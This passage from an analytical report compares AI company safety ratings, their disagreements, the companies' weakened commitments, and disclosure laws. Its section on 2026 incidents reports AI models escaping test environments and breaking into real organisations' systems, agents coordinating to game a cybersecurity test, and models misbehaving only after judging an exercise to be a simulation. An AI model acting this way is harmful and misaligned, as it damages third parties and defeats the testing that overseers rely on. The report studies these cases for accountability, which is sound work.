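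Once the researchers had the weights, they could compare any two agencies. Scope divergence came from the categories that only one agency covered. For the categories both covered, they recalculated the two ratings with identical weights, so any difference had to come from the category scores. This difference was the measurement divergence, and the rest of the gap between the ratings was due to weights.

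On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. A second method of calculation made scope as important as measurement, so the split between those two is uncertain, but weights mattered little under both methods. Agencies disagreed even on simple facts. The correlation between their scores on whether a company's chief executive also chairs the board was only 0.59.

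Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect. An agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others, beyond what the company and the category could explain. The effect accounted for about 15% of the variation in category scores. This may be because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so a good general impression of a company affects every score they give it.

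### The three causes in AI ratings

Nobody can currently repeat this calculation for AI companies. Five or eight shared companies are far too few to estimate the weights, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers don't disclose the weights they use. The ESG percentages probably wouldn't apply to AI ratings, because the AI projects set out to measure different things, while ESG agencies all claim to measure roughly the same thing. Scope should therefore cause a larger share of the disagreement among AI ratings.

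Microsoft ranked first with Ranking Digital Rights and joint sixth with SaferAI, two projects whose scopes barely overlap. Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2025 RDR Index* (2025) reports, for example, that half of its companies published no figures on government demands for user data. SaferAI's standard is about catastrophic risk and doesn't cover such demands, so readers can infer almost nothing about Microsoft's rank with one project from its rank with the other.

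The rankings also measure shared subjects differently. Both SaferAI and the Foundation Model Transparency Index assess a company's risk thresholds. A company that discloses it has none earns a full point on the transparency index, but SaferAI would give it no credit. The weights differ too. Whistleblowing makes up 12.5% of the AI Safety Index (3/4 × 1/6) if reviewers count each indicator in a domain equally, compared with 1% of the transparency index.

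A rater effect is also plausible, particularly in the AI Safety Index, where one reviewer can grade the same company in several domains. SaferAI reduced this risk by having one researcher score governance and another score the rest. Outsiders can't test for the effect in the AI Safety Index because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

The ratings differ most clearly on Meta and Google DeepMind. The AI Safety Index, the transparency index and Ranking Digital Rights all rank Google above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta ahead, by 21% to 20%. Stelling and colleagues themselves contrast this result with AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

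AI Lab Watch had a much wider scope than SaferAI. Stein-Perlman (2025) listed actions that companies could take to make AI safer and collected public information on what seven companies were doing. One category covered planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities appear soon and that AI turns out to be hard to make safe. Google DeepMind scored 26% in that category, Anthropic 14%, and Meta zero.

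Stein-Perlman's post announcing the scorecard, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, says "I don't feel great about the numbers" and describes the project mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing. That is a reasonable defence, but it also suggests that the exact size of the 15-point gap doesn't mean much.

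The AI Safety Index allows a closer comparison, because its safety frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators. The table sets all these results side by side:

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta | How it differs from SaferAI's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, 2025, all safety work | 20% | 5% | Scope, measurement, weights and date |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2025, frameworks only | D+ | D+ | Measurement, weights and date |
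| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025, frameworks only | C+ | D+ | Measurement and weights |
| SaferAI's paper, about December 2025 | 20% | 21% | |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026, frameworks only | C | C- | Measurement, weights and date |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the contrast with AI Lab Watch to their narrow focus on frameworks, while other raters also count safety research and model cards. This probably explains most of the contrast, but the scores alone can't confirm it because the two ratings also differ in many other ways.

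The Winter 2025 grades are more informative because the institute's reviewers used the same four sets of indicators as SaferAI, and their evidence ended on 8 November 2025, about a month before SaferAI's. Scope and date therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two ratings, which leaves measurement and weights as the main explanations.

Weights could explain why the order changed. In SaferAI's figures, Google DeepMind leads Meta by seven points on risk treatment and trails by one, six and four points on the other three domains. If risk treatment counted for more than about 34% of the total instead of a quarter, and the other domains shared the rest equally, the same scores would put Google DeepMind ahead.

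But different weights probably don't explain all of the disagreement. The reviewers gave Google DeepMind and OpenAI the same grade, C+, whereas SaferAI scored OpenAI higher on all four domains, by between 7 and 24 points, so no weighting of those domains could produce a tie. The same letter grade may cover somewhat different scores, and the reviewers might also have weighted the details within each domain differently. Still, the most likely explanation is that the reviewers judged the documents themselves differently from SaferAI.

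The institute's reviewers call Meta's framework relatively comprehensive and note that it alone has thresholds based on outcomes, but they object that the trigger for acting is too high. SaferAI scores whether a company has defined its thresholds, not how strict they are, so it gives Meta credit for the same thresholds that the reviewers criticised.

SaferAI also credits Meta for publishing scenarios that show how a model could lead to each catastrophe, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish without help. Meta got the highest score of the twelve for risk modelling, at 41%. Google DeepMind's framework covers more kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, but it lost points for relying more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

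The other rows show that such comparisons are unstable over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave both companies a D+ for their frameworks. Two reviewers joined the panel for the next edition, and Google DeepMind's grade rose by a full letter. By Summer 2026, two reviewers had left, one had joined, and both companies had issued new frameworks. The gap between their grades had shrunk to a third of a letter. Nobody can tell from the grades how much of this movement was due to the frameworks and how much to the reviewers.

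SaferAI's own results also changed. In the score sheet published as the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), Meta led Google DeepMind on risk identification by 33% to 17%. In the later paper, it led by 23% to 22%. Google DeepMind led Meta on governance by 16% to 15% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), but trailed by 11% to 15% in the later paper. SaferAI kept the same domains and weights, so these changes must come from revised documents, changes to the indicators or different scoring.

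Meta's one-point lead therefore matters much less than the full letter grade between the two companies in Winter 2025. A reader's view of that gap should depend on whether a framework deserves credit for clear but lenient thresholds.

### When one rating borrows from another

SaferAI's ratings and the AI Safety Index aren't fully independent, so agreement between them may reflect the same mistake. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's evidence for the index included SaferAI's percentage for every indicator. For the 2026 edition, according to the institute, SaferAI supplied the evidence it had collected on companies' frameworks. The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research in the index's existential safety domain, adding newer work and companies that the list left out.

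If SaferAI's staff overlooked an important passage in a framework, the institute's reviewers might never see it, and both ratings would be too low. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a company's true quality, an error that both ratings share, and an error of its own:

first rating = quality + shared error + first rater's error

second rating = quality + shared error + second rater's error

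Suppose also that the three parts are unrelated and vary equally between companies. The two ratings then share two of their three parts, so their correlation is 2/3, or 0.67. If the errors were just as large but entirely separate, each rating would be as accurate as before, but the two would share only quality, and their correlation would be 1/3, or 0.33.

Two of the six ESG ratings that Berg and colleagues studied, KLD and MSCI, came from the same provider and probably used very similar data. Differences in measurement accounted for only 17% of their disagreement, compared with 56% for the average pair. The two ratings differed mainly in scope, but their similar scores on shared topics do not show that either was right.

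The frameworks domain makes up only a sixth of the AI Safety Index's total score. Estimating each company's score without it doesn't change the order of the five companies that both ratings cover, so the correlation with SaferAI stays at 0.9. The borrowed indicators therefore don't explain the agreement between the two ratings.

The two projects are still not fully independent, because both rely heavily on what companies say about themselves. A company that overstated its safeguards in its framework and model cards could gain points from both. The agreement between the AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index is probably better evidence than the 0.9 correlation, even though it is lower, because the transparency team wrote its own indicators and collected its own evidence. However, that team also works mainly from companies' statements.

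### Whether the ratings contradict each other

Stelling and colleagues argue that the different assessments "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different parts of safety practice. This is right where the assessments differ in scope. Google DeepMind can publish more safety research than Meta and still have a vaguer framework, and a reader learns more from those two facts than from a combined score.

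The argument is weaker for the Winter 2025 grades, where the institute's reviewers and SaferAI assessed the same kind of document against the same indicators but disagreed about which company's was better. Both may have had good reasons, but their results can't both be a reliable guide to the quality of the frameworks. Calling the results complementary makes it too easy to avoid asking which group assessed the documents better.

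Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose resolving the disagreement between ESG ratings by making all raters use a single standard, since this would fix an imperfect measure in place, give companies a stable target to manipulate and discourage research into better measures. They also find that the existing ratings contain useful information despite disagreeing, especially about stock returns. The case against a single standard seems at least as strong for AI, where methods for analysing risk are still immature.

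A smaller and more useful step would be for the institute's reviewers to score a few frameworks with SaferAI's indicators and weights and publish the results. Any difference from SaferAI's scores would then be measurement divergence, and readers could trace it to particular passages in the frameworks, such as Meta's thresholds.

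## Whether scores track what companies do

The companies with the best safety ratings have weakened some of their most important promises, and in 2026 they disclosed serious incidents involving their own models. This doesn't prove the ratings wrong, since a company can avoid both by making no promises and not looking for incidents. But it does make it hard to tell whether companies with higher scores behave better. There is also little evidence that ratings improve conduct.

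### Broken and weakened promises

xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card is one of the clearest broken promises. Stelling and colleagues add that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific danger thresholds, and that Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. The final framework followed in August, without those thresholds. Google was also late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, which led British lawmakers to question it about its public commitments, according to Stanford HAI. And eight of the twenty companies that promised a safety framework at Seoul had failed to publish one, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports.

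These cases fit the AI Safety Index fairly well, since xAI, Mistral and Z.ai all broke promises and rank in the bottom five. But the fit is partly circular, because the index has an indicator on the Seoul commitments and a domain on frameworks, so breaking the Seoul promise directly lowers a company's grade.

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In February 2025, xAI's framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies, but by August it said only that xAI "may notify" them. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils that oversaw it, but the September 2025 version refers to an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered both companies' scores on the affected indicators. A rating of documents can therefore reveal a weakened promise once someone rescores it, but it can't show whether a company broke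 a promise.

The most important changes concern pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic published a long explanation of its change. Some of the pledges now depend on what competitors do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces this condition through successive versions of the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's first policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the company's policy allowed them if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025.

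The companies argue that strict safeguards achieve little if criminals can use an equally capable model from someone else. Williams and colleagues answer that a company would first have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous and has weaker safeguards, when companies struggle to assess even their own models. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds risk even if the first stays on the market. Because of these clauses, what a company will do depends on its rivals, so raters cannot predict it from the company's framework alone.

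The four companies that weakened their pause pledges are also the top four in the AI Safety Index. This is weak evidence against the index, because four of the five companies below them have published no framework and so had no comparable pledge to weaken. A fairer test would compare companies that made the same promises.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing their models, protecting the weights and reporting limitations. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs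 of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Eight of the companies also have a SaferAI score:

| Company | White House commitments | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
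| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The rank correlation is about 0.86, and fewer than one in 100 random orderings would match as closely. So companies with stronger written frameworks tend to have more public evidence that they kept a different set of promises. This is some of the best available support for SaferAI's scores.

Agreement with the Foundation Model Transparency Index is much weaker. Across six shared companies the correlation is about −0.3, mainly because IBM scored 95 for transparency and only 53% on the commitments. Without IBM it is about 0.3. The two studies share two authors and a similar method, so the scores probably differ because a company can get a transparency point for admitting that it doesn't do something, whereas Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that it does.

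Their study still doesn't measure conduct directly. It excludes news reports, leaks and outside analysis, and the companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it gets zero for that commitment. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero on this commitment. The abstract gives the average as 17% and the results section gives 22.9%, but the second figure must be too high. None of the other five companies got all three available points, so the total was at most 10 out of 48, or 21%.

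Companies could also earn points without doing much. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking, many because they make no audio or image models. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also had no record of what companies were doing before 2023, so they couldn't tell how much of the companies' behaviour the commitments had caused.

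### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, describes hundreds of agents coordinating on a message board to do better on a cybersecurity test. Later that month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

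These are the two highest-rated companies in both safety ratings. The AI Safety Index had just given OpenAI first place for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. Indicators on testing therefore show that a company runs tests, but they are weak evidence that those tests find serious misbehaviour.

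It would be a mistake to go further and rank companies by their incidents. The number the public sees depends on four things:

published incidents = test runs × incident rate × share detected × share published

An invented example shows how misleading the result can be:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents per 100,000 runs | 1 | 5 |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 5 |
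| Share detected | 80% | 40% |
| Share of those published | 100% | 50% |
| Published incidents | 8 | 1 |

Firm A looks eight times worse, although its models misbehave a fifth as often. The same applies to products, because a chatbot with a billion users has more chances to cause harm than one with a million.

A company that never searches its logs would have no incidents to disclose. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, so without Anthropic's search the public might never have heard of the intrusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI learned of three of those four cases, all from June, only in August or September. By then it was publishing such cases on a dedicated page, which listed 19 by mid-October.

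Rates have the same problem as counts. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real systems, or one in 23,500. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found seven such runs in all, or one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, even though it covers the same company and nearly the same incidents. Definitions vary too. Mills reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, but these included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most weren't known to have caused harm.

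How a company responds to an incident is probably a better measure of its conduct. Anthropic found its first three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

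The AI Safety Index ranks these companies in the same order, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and OpenAI ahead of Google. But two rankings of three companies would match by chance one time in six, and the delays aren't strictly comparable, since one measures how long a company took to tell a government and another how long it took to tell the public. Anthropic's delay is also measured only from the day it found the incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

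### Whether being scored changes a company

The best evidence that a rating changes what companies do comes from the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to the team's paper on that edition, the 14 developers each published previously undisclosed information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. These disclosures came in reports the index team had asked for, so the index very likely caused most of them. But publishing a fact is a smaller change than adopting a new safeguard, and the effect doesn't seem to have lasted. A year later, most of the developers the team approached declined to write a report, and some of those that took part had stopped disclosing things they disclosed in 2024.

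Evidence that the safety ratings influence companies is weaker. Max Tegmark told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he chairs the institute and gave no example. xAI answered the survey for one edition and ignored the next. This could mean bad grades discourage cooperation, though xAI may have had other reasons.

Companies have revised their safety frameworks since SaferAI began scoring them, but not always as SaferAI wanted. xAI and Google DeepMind released weaker versions one and two months, respectively, after its July 2025 ratings. Where frameworks have become fuller, the law is at least as likely a cause as the ratings. The Future of Life Institute itself links the latest updates to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

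Ratings may also work indirectly, by giving campaigners information they can use. Kogen's 2024 study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, cited by Wang and colleagues, drew on internal documents and interviews that included representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. It found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. That helps campaigners, but it doesn't show that the companies then treated their users better.

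Public alarm has had a much more visible effect. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set up its disclosure page, and in September it paused training of its most capable models. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records that OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic began searching its logs two days after OpenAI's disclosure and cites that disclosure as the reason. The law explains only part of this. Fischer and Presta find that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in California's reporting law. The EU does have a reporting rule, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

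To isolate the effect of a rating, researchers could look only at disclosures that no law requires and compare those that earn points with similar ones that don't:

effect of the rating = change in scored disclosures − change in unscored disclosures

If companies published 12 percentage points more of the scored items and 7 points more of the unscored items, general pressure would explain about 7 points and the rating about 5. The 2025 overhaul of the transparency index allows a test in reverse, because the team dropped some old indicators and kept nine unchanged. If companies have since stopped publishing the dropped items faster than the nine, they were probably publishing the dropped items to raise their scores.

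### How to test a rating

A convincing test of whether a rating predicts conduct would use scores published before the conduct became known. It would also need an outcome that outsiders can observe in the same way for every company. A simple example is whether a developer publishes its promised safety results on the day it releases a model. Twelve companies with four releases each would provide 48 observations in a year, though releases by the same company aren't independent of each other. The rating should also predict conduct better than an obvious alternative, such as company size.

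Scores could also be compared with how companies' models behave. After its incidents, Anthropic built an exercise that recreates one of them and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. If outside testers ran the same exercise on every rated company's models, the results wouldn't depend on how many users a company has or how much it discloses. But they might not show how the models would act in a real system, because the newer models misbehaved only after stating that the exercise was a simulation.

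The closest existing study, *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), compares AI incidents with the risks that companies describe in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved a company that files there. Even when any warning in the same broad area of risk, out of seven, counted as a match, 42% of incidents had none. The researchers also shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents, to test whether the matches were better than a company would get by listing every risk it could think of. A study of safety frameworks could use the same check, because a long framework will mention almost anything that later goes wrong.

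Stelling and colleagues suggest comparing the strength of companies' commitments with their documented practice, but leave this to further work. The Future of Life Institute instead includes companies' records in the grade, through indicators on past incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. This makes the grade more informative, but the institute would have to use later incidents to show that the grade predicts them. The evidence for its Summer 2026 grades ends on 3 June, before any of the July disclosures. METR has been investigating incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Similar investigations at the lower-rated companies would show whether those companies have fewer incidents or are only aware of fewer.

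## Why scores do not carry across countries and sectors

Companies in different countries and industries are harder to compare than two American developers. Local law affects what a company publishes and what it tells only a regulator. A bank that buys an AI model also has much less control over it than its developer, so the same indicators don't suit both. New laws in the United States and Europe will give raters more evidence in common, although regulators will keep some of the most useful parts confidential.

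### What Chinese companies tell regulators

American developers have mostly published their safety information voluntarily, in safety frameworks and model cards. In China, companies have to give some similar information to the government, as the Future of Life Institute explains to its reviewers in a briefing on Chinese law. National rules require companies to file details of their algorithms, assess the security of a service before launch, label AI-generated content and keep records of where training data came from. Fines can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. A rater who reads only public documents sees little of what companies do to comply with these rules.

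The briefing covers everything from national statutes to speeches by senior officials and explains how much force each has in practice. Recommended technical standards are the easiest to misread. China's standard on security requirements for generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, isn't binding, but it sets out how to do the security assessment that binding rules require, and regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has complied. An American reader might mistake it for a voluntary industry code. Companies may also adapt early to drafts that have no legal force. The institute considers it unclear whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China.

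The briefing can stop reviewers from assuming that a company does nothing because it publishes nothing. For example, a reviewer who knows that Chinese companies must label AI-generated content won't assume that a company doesn't label it just because it has no public labelling policy. But reviewers can't learn from the briefing what a particular company put in its filings, how well it did its assessment or whether the regulator found problems.

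Knowing the law can also make a low grade more convincing. According to the institute, China has no binding national rule or standard that explicitly covers the risks of frontier AI or how to assess them. The city of Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk AI but doesn't specify which risks, and its rules don't apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which come from Beijing and Zhejiang. The institute found no details of tests for biological or chemical risks from the three companies' main models, and all three got an F for risk assessment. They may have run such tests, but no law required them to report the results in confidence, so confidential filings probably don't explain the missing details.

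Reviewers still have to decide whether obeying the law deserves credit. The institute uses identical words for all three companies, writing that the rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment" and not independent leadership on safety. Yet their total scores range from 0.47 to 0.88, and national rules that apply to all three can't explain the gap. The institute could measure the briefing's effect by having reviewers grade the companies before and after reading it.

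The same problem arises outside China. Mistral, which is French, publishes no whistleblowing policy and got an F for governance. But the EU's Whistleblower Protection Directive of 2019 requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for reporting breaches of EU law, so Mistral very probably has one. The channel might not cover the dangers of a new model, and staff might not trust it. Still, when a French company publishes no policy, that is weaker evidence that it has no channel than it would be in a country without such a law.

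### Language, surveys and samples

Translation can change what a company appears to do. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a "security assessment" may cover what English speakers would call safety, such as whether a chatbot gives discriminatory answers. A rater who searches translated documents for "safety" could miss that assessment. Some documents may have no English version. The Global Index on Responsible AI hires a local researcher in each country, which would be expensive for a small team that rates a dozen companies. A cheaper safeguard is to have a native speaker recheck only the scores of zero, because overlooking a document usually leads to a zero.

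A model can refuse a dangerous request in English and answer the same request in a language its developer tested less, so an English benchmark is weak evidence of how safe the model is for people who use it in Hausa or Thai. New laws in New York and Illinois will require developers to list the languages each new frontier model supports. Raters could compare that list with the languages the developer tested the model in.

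Unanswered surveys can also bias scores by country. In the AI Safety Index, four of the five American companies returned the questionnaire, counting Google DeepMind as American because its owner is. Only one of the four companies from other countries did. The answers therefore fill gaps mostly in the evidence about American companies, which may explain some of their lead.

The choice of companies further weakens national comparisons. The five American companies in the AI Safety Index average 1.78 points and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but Europe's average is the score of a single company, Mistral, at 0.33. The institute calls the contrast between the EU's strict regulation and Mistral's last place "European dissonance", but one company is weak evidence for it. The institute also chooses companies mainly by their models' capability, which leaves out developers with weaker models, even though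 some of those developers may have better safety practices.

SaferAI's sample includes only companies that signed the Seoul commitments and then published a framework, and no Chinese company did both. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, while Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed but published no framework. For the United Arab Emirates, the sample includes G42, which came third, but not the Technology Innovation Institute, which also signed without publishing one. A national average from these ratings would therefore leave out companies that promised a framework and did not publish it.

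### A developer, a bank and a mining company

Differences between industries go deeper than disclosure, because companies that use AI in different ways face different risks.

| | Developer | Bank that buys a model | Mining company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | The model helps someone make a weapon, or escapes human control | The bank refuses loans unfairly or leaks customers' data | A driverless truck hits a worker, or drivers lose their jobs |
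| Control over the model | Trains it and can change or withdraw it | Chooses the supplier and the uses, and can add filters | Often gets it inside a machine, but decides where and when to run it |
| Useful indicators | Tests for dangerous abilities, protection of model weights, rules for pausing | Checks on suppliers, tests for biased decisions, appeals to a human | Safety tests on site, emergency stops, retraining for drivers |

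A bank that uses a model over the internet has no weights to protect, and few banks could test whether the model helps people make weapons. If a rater scored the bank on these indicators, its zeros would not show how it treats its customers. The supplier's rating wouldn't show this either, because a bank could buy a model from the highest-rated developer and use it to reject loan applications with no right of appeal.

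Disclosure duties also differ between industries in the same country. In China, both financial regulators and the agencies that regulate AI in general oversee banks' use of AI, and healthcare and autonomous driving have their own rules. A rater who knows a country's general AI law may therefore still misinterpret why a bank has not disclosed something.

Raters could give every company the same indicators and allow for those that don't apply, but the score then depends heavily on how they do it. Suppose a rater uses ten equally weighted indicators. A developer meets six of them, so it scores 60%. Only three apply to a mining company, which meets two:

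counting the other seven as zero: 2 / 10 = 20%

leaving them out: 2 / 3 = 67%

The mining company scores either far below the developer or slightly above it, depending on whether the seven indicators that don't apply to it are counted. Leaving them out is fairer, and Ranking Digital Rights does this with questions that don't apply. But each remaining indicator is then worth 33 points to the mining company and only 10 to the developer. Someone also has to decide which indicators apply, and companies have a reason to argue that the hard ones don't.

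The mining company's 67% is more useful when compared with another mining company's score. Within one industry, a rater can also ask more specific questions, such as how often workers had to stop a driverless truck by hand.

### Why raters have not agreed on a method

Raters write for different readers. SaferAI wants the public to be able to hold developers to their commitments, Ranking Digital Rights is concerned with users' rights, and the AI Company Data Initiative works with investors and the companies themselves. A trade union might care most about how a developer's suppliers pay their workers, while a bank's purchasing team might care most about where the developer stores the bank's data. A single score that weighted both concerns would not suit either reader very well.

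Responsible AI also has no settled definition, and raters disagree even on narrower subjects. Stelling and colleagues cite two earlier proposals for judging safety frameworks, one with seven criteria graded from A to F and the other with nine broad criteria such as clarity and robustness. They use 65 criteria of their own. They expect a framework that scores well on the 65 to do well on the broader criteria too. This is plausible, but nobody can check it against the original proposals because neither included scores.

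The lack of audited evidence is probably a bigger obstacle. Financial analysts can disagree about what a company is worth, but they start from the same audited accounts. AI raters have no equivalent, so they rely on different substitutes, such as policy wording, expert opinion or the number of facts a company discloses. Some of their disagreements are about which substitute is best, and these would matter less if the evidence were better.

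Raters also have to revise their indicators as AI improves. "Capture the flag" exercises measure a model's hacking ability by having it break into practice systems. According to the evidence the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the challenges in one such test, Cybench, and Anthropic thinks nearly all tests of this type are now too easy for the latest models. Giving a company credit for running one made sense when the results still distinguished safer models from more dangerous ones. The indicator becomes less informative as models improve, but replacing it makes scores from different years harder to compare.

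Raters may also have self-interested reasons to keep their own methods. A new edition with new findings attracts attention, and an organisation that adopted a competitor's method might find it harder to raise money. There is no direct evidence that these incentives affect their choices. The Future of Life Institute kept all 35 of its previous indicators in 2026 and added two, so raters can evidently resist any pressure to change.

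### What new laws and standards could supply

Six laws, reporting schemes and standards could give raters some shared basis for scoring companies. Three are American state laws, which apply mainly to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

| | Whom it covers | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 | Indicators it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that choose to sign | Little, since frameworks go to the EU's AI Office | In use, and voluntary | Quality of risk tests |
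| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Frameworks, and a report with each new model | In force since 1 January 2026 | Thresholds, security, outside testing |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, for models developed or used in New York | The same, plus a list of large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same |
| Illinois' SB 315 | The same thresholds | The same, plus edited audit reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Whether a company keeps its commitments |
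| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | AI developers that volunteer | Their answers to common questions | In use, and run by the OECD | Governance and risk management |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Usually just a certificate | In use since 2023, and voluntary | Whether a company has a system for managing AI |

California's and New York's laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Illinois' law has very similar wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three states. A framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights, outside testing and the risks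 of models that only the company's own staff use. Raters could organise their evidence under these ten headings.

The headings won't make the contents comparable. An analysis for the California State Assembly notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. One company could give a number for each threshold, another could describe in general terms how it would recognise danger, and both might comply. The laws also leave out many smaller developers. IBM got the highest score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index for Granite 3 8B, a small model that is almost certainly below the laws' threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

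New York may be able to improve on this. The preamble to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that revised the RAISE Act, states that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information, and calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The law mostly lists subjects for disclosures to cover, but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules and require further reports, so it could prescribe a common format. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the office hasn't yet had a chance to show how it will use these powers.

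California is further ahead. SB 53's main duties began on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), so raters can already use the documents it requires. In November 2026 the state also sued OpenAI. California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A trial could make internal documents public, which would help raters judge OpenAI but give them nothing comparable on companies that had not been sued.

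### Illinois' audits and the problem of confidentiality

Illinois will come closest to supplying the audited evidence that raters lack. From 2028, the state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. It must give the auditor access to all the material reasonably needed, including unedited versions of what it publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with sensitive details removed.

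The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A rater who now gives credit for a promise to test every model could then use the report to check whether the company kept it. This would be new information about most developers. Seven of the twelve companies in SaferAI's ratings got 0% for involving internal auditors, and few have committed to using outside auditors.

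An auditor who finds that a company followed its framework hasn't shown that the framework is good. A developer with very lenient thresholds could pass easily, while one with strict rules might have several breaches. Raters who rewarded clean audits alone would give companies a reason to promise less. They would do better to score the strength of the commitments separately from whether the company kept them. Auditors may also apply different standards, since the law refers to accepted practice and little exists yet for AI safety.

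The law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, so raters could collect them automatically and spend their time judging the contents.

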